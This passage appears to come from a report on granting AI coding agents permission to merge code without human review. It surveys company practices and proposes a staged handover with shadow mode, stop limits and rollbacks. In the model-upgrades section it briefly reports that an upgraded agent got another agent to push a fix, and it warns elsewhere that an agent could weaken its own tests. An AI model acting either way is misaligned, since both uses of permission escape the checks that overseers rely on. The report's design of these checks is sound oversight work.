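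Spotify also began with narrow jobs. In *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, Spotify, which sells the system, reports merging over 2.5 million automated maintenance changes in several years, the vast majority without human involvement. Much of this record comes from ordinary scripts making simple changes, so it doesn't show how an agent would handle a vague complaint.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents do most of the work on over 93% of the customer-service software company's pull requests, and that over 19% merge with automatic approval and no human reviewer. A pilot of just over 100 changes had no reverts, but by the rule of three the true revert rate could still be nearly 3%. Over the next four weeks, the company released 497 changes that no person had reviewed.

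Intercom reports that it reverts 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare code written by AI with code written by people, whoever reviewed it, and people may be writing the harder changes. Intercom also says that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. If every change needed a person's approval then, this would be true however good the reviewers were. The company has a stake in the result, since it built the system and aims to have AI approve more than half of its pull requests. Intercom expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it go live and be ready to roll it back, which nobody does for the equipment agent.

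The Claude Code team decides who reviews a change by how critical the code is. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed two members of the team in July. They said that named owners review every change to the most critical parts by hand, including the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model, while Claude does the whole review for changes to the product's outer layers. The team took more than six months to get there, and dropped human review for a group of files only when the review agent was catching all the issues there, which can only mean all the issues somebody knew about. Anthropic, which sells both Claude Code and a review product, left approval to people when it launched the review product, so the Claude Code team now trusts its reviewer further than the company first asked customers to.

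Swerdlow's *Prompt to Prod* describes a project at the game platform Roblox to take a written request to a live experiment on the company's homepage without human help. The old process involved people at 18 points. Most of the work went into making mistakes easier to catch and undo. The team had to add missing tests, test deployments and automatic rollback before it could trust an agent with the job. Roblox also had to drop its rule that a person must review every code change, which its compliance staff at first refused to do.

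Roblox's team found that developers adopted close to 70% of review suggestions from AI and 55% of those from people. A developer can adopt a suggestion that prevents no harm, so these figures don't show which reviewer catches more faults. Only a small subset of Roblox's changes, mainly homepage changes and experiments, goes live without a person looking at the code. When an audience member asked whether this had ever caused trouble, Swerdlow, who leads the work, described the safeguards but gave no failure rate.

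### Incidents among Faros customers

The measurement company Faros reports much worse results. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers over two years and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher, as already mentioned, and merges without any review, by a person or an agent, were 31.3% higher. Faros found that results worsened in the same way at companies with strong engineering practices.

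The 242.7% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, in which monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2%. If the number of developers had stayed the same, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36%. Different companies may have supplied the data for each measure, which could explain the gap. These are also correlations, and because agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, the data describe people who use AI tools heavily rather than unattended agents.

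*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) notes that Faros sells into this market, but takes the rise in unreviewed merges seriously because nobody had decided to stop reviewing; reviewers just couldn't keep up. Vercel, by contrast, chose which changes to leave unread and watched what happened to them. Faros similarly recommends human review for high-stakes code, agent review for some lower-risk code, and no merges without one or the other.

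### A handover plan for the equipment tool

The company can hand over permissions in four stages. In *shadow mode*, the agent does all its usual work and records whether it would release each change, but a person decides. The agent then gets permission to release low-risk changes, then all reversible changes, and finally to choose its own work. If the agent reaches a stop limit, it is paused until someone has investigated. Some events also move it back a stage, even if nothing has gone wrong.

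| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Stop limits | What sends the agent back a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Permission limits are in place, and a practice rollback and restore have worked | Any use of a key or system outside its permissions | There is no lower stage, so the company repairs the agent or gives up |
| Low-risk changes | 200 changes in shadow mode, with no harmful change that the agent would have released. The checks stop every planted fault in access, spending or email | Two reverts in 100 changes, or any harm beyond wording and layout | A new model or harness, or a risky change that the system labelled low risk |
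| All reversible changes | 450 low-risk changes with no known harm, and successful practice rollbacks that include database changes | Two reverts in 100 changes, a failed rollback, or any harm that a rollback can't undo | A new model or harness, or access to another system |
| Choice of work | Three months in which the office manager agrees with 95% of the agent's choices | Two unwanted changes in a month, or any change to a spending or access rule without its owner's approval | A new model or harness, or a major change in company policy |

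The limits from earlier stages continue to apply in later ones.

Shadow mode would take about ten weeks and cost $6,000 in reviews. The developer should decide on each change before seeing the agent's verdict, to avoid being influenced by it. A clean result would still prove little. If q is 0.5%, 200 changes will include one harmful change on average, and a developer who catches 30% of harmful changes will probably miss it. Shadow mode is better at revealing frequent mistakes and misunderstood requests, while the planted faults provide better evidence about rare problems.

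As a halfway step, the software company Ona has a bot approve low-risk changes while a person still clicks the merge button, according to Stark. This cut the median wait for a first approval from 2 hours 49 minutes to under five minutes. The equipment tool could do the same for its first few weeks of low-risk changes, as long as nobody treats the click as proof that a person read the code.

#### Low-risk changes

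At first, only wording and layout changes should count as low risk, and the release system should identify them from the files they affect. Vercel also counts changes to tests as low risk, but Meta won't automatically merge changes from instructions with "test" in their name. Meta's rule suits the equipment tool better, because the tool's agent could otherwise weaken its own checks. Wording changes still need the automatic checks. Intercom's review agent once flagged a one-line text change that looked harmless but contradicted a rule elsewhere in the code.

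The company can also copy Meta's cap and delay. The release system could allow up to eight releases a day, twice the usual number, and wait an hour before each one. During that hour, the office manager could read a one-sentence description of the change and decide whether to stop it.

A limit of two reverts in 100 changes is more useful here than Vercel's percentage limits, which wouldn't work because one revert in a week of 20 changes is already 5%. If the real revert rate is 0.4%, about the same as Vercel's reviewed changes, the agent has a 6% chance of reaching the limit in any 100 changes. If the rate is 3%, the chance is 80%.

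#### Reversible changes

At 900 low-risk changes a year, reaching 450 would take six months. If none of them caused harm, the rate of harm among low-risk changes would probably be below 0.7%. This would be weak evidence about other kinds of change, so the limits start again at zero in the new stage.

A change is reversible only if a rollback would undo everything that matters. A new filter on the requests page is reversible, but a change to who can see private notes isn't. The rule about deputies isn't either, because the company might still have to pay for furniture that a deputy had wrongly approved. The last two changes should keep their human sign-off.

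#### Model upgrades

A new model can use existing permissions in ways the previous model didn't, as Anthropic found when its upgraded agent asked another agent to push a fix. But new models can arrive every two and a half months, so if each one had to spend ten weeks in shadow mode, the agent would spend nearly all its time there.

A shorter test is more practical. The new version could redo old tickets in a copy of the tool, then be tested on the planted faults, and then work for two weeks at the stage below its predecessor's. It would make only about 40 changes in those two weeks, enough to reveal a model that fails often but not one that fails once in 200 changes. Reviewing all 40 would cost $1,200. The company could also skip some upgrades if the current model does the job well.

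#### Choice of work

Letting agents choose their own work comes last because the evidence for it is weakest. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a solo developer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen still writes detailed plans before the agents start, so a person decides what each change is for.

The equipment agent can practise during the earlier stages by listing which complaints it would act on and what it would build. The office manager decides, and the company records how often they agree. Disagreements will show whether the agent is ignoring quieter users or proposing rules that nobody wants.

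Reading a one-sentence proposal costs about $1. If 2% of proposals are unwanted and the office manager notices half of them, reading the proposals saves money if an unwanted change costs more than $100 on average. The threshold for reading code is much higher, so the company could reasonably let the agent release every reversible change without code review and still have the office manager choose which changes it makes.
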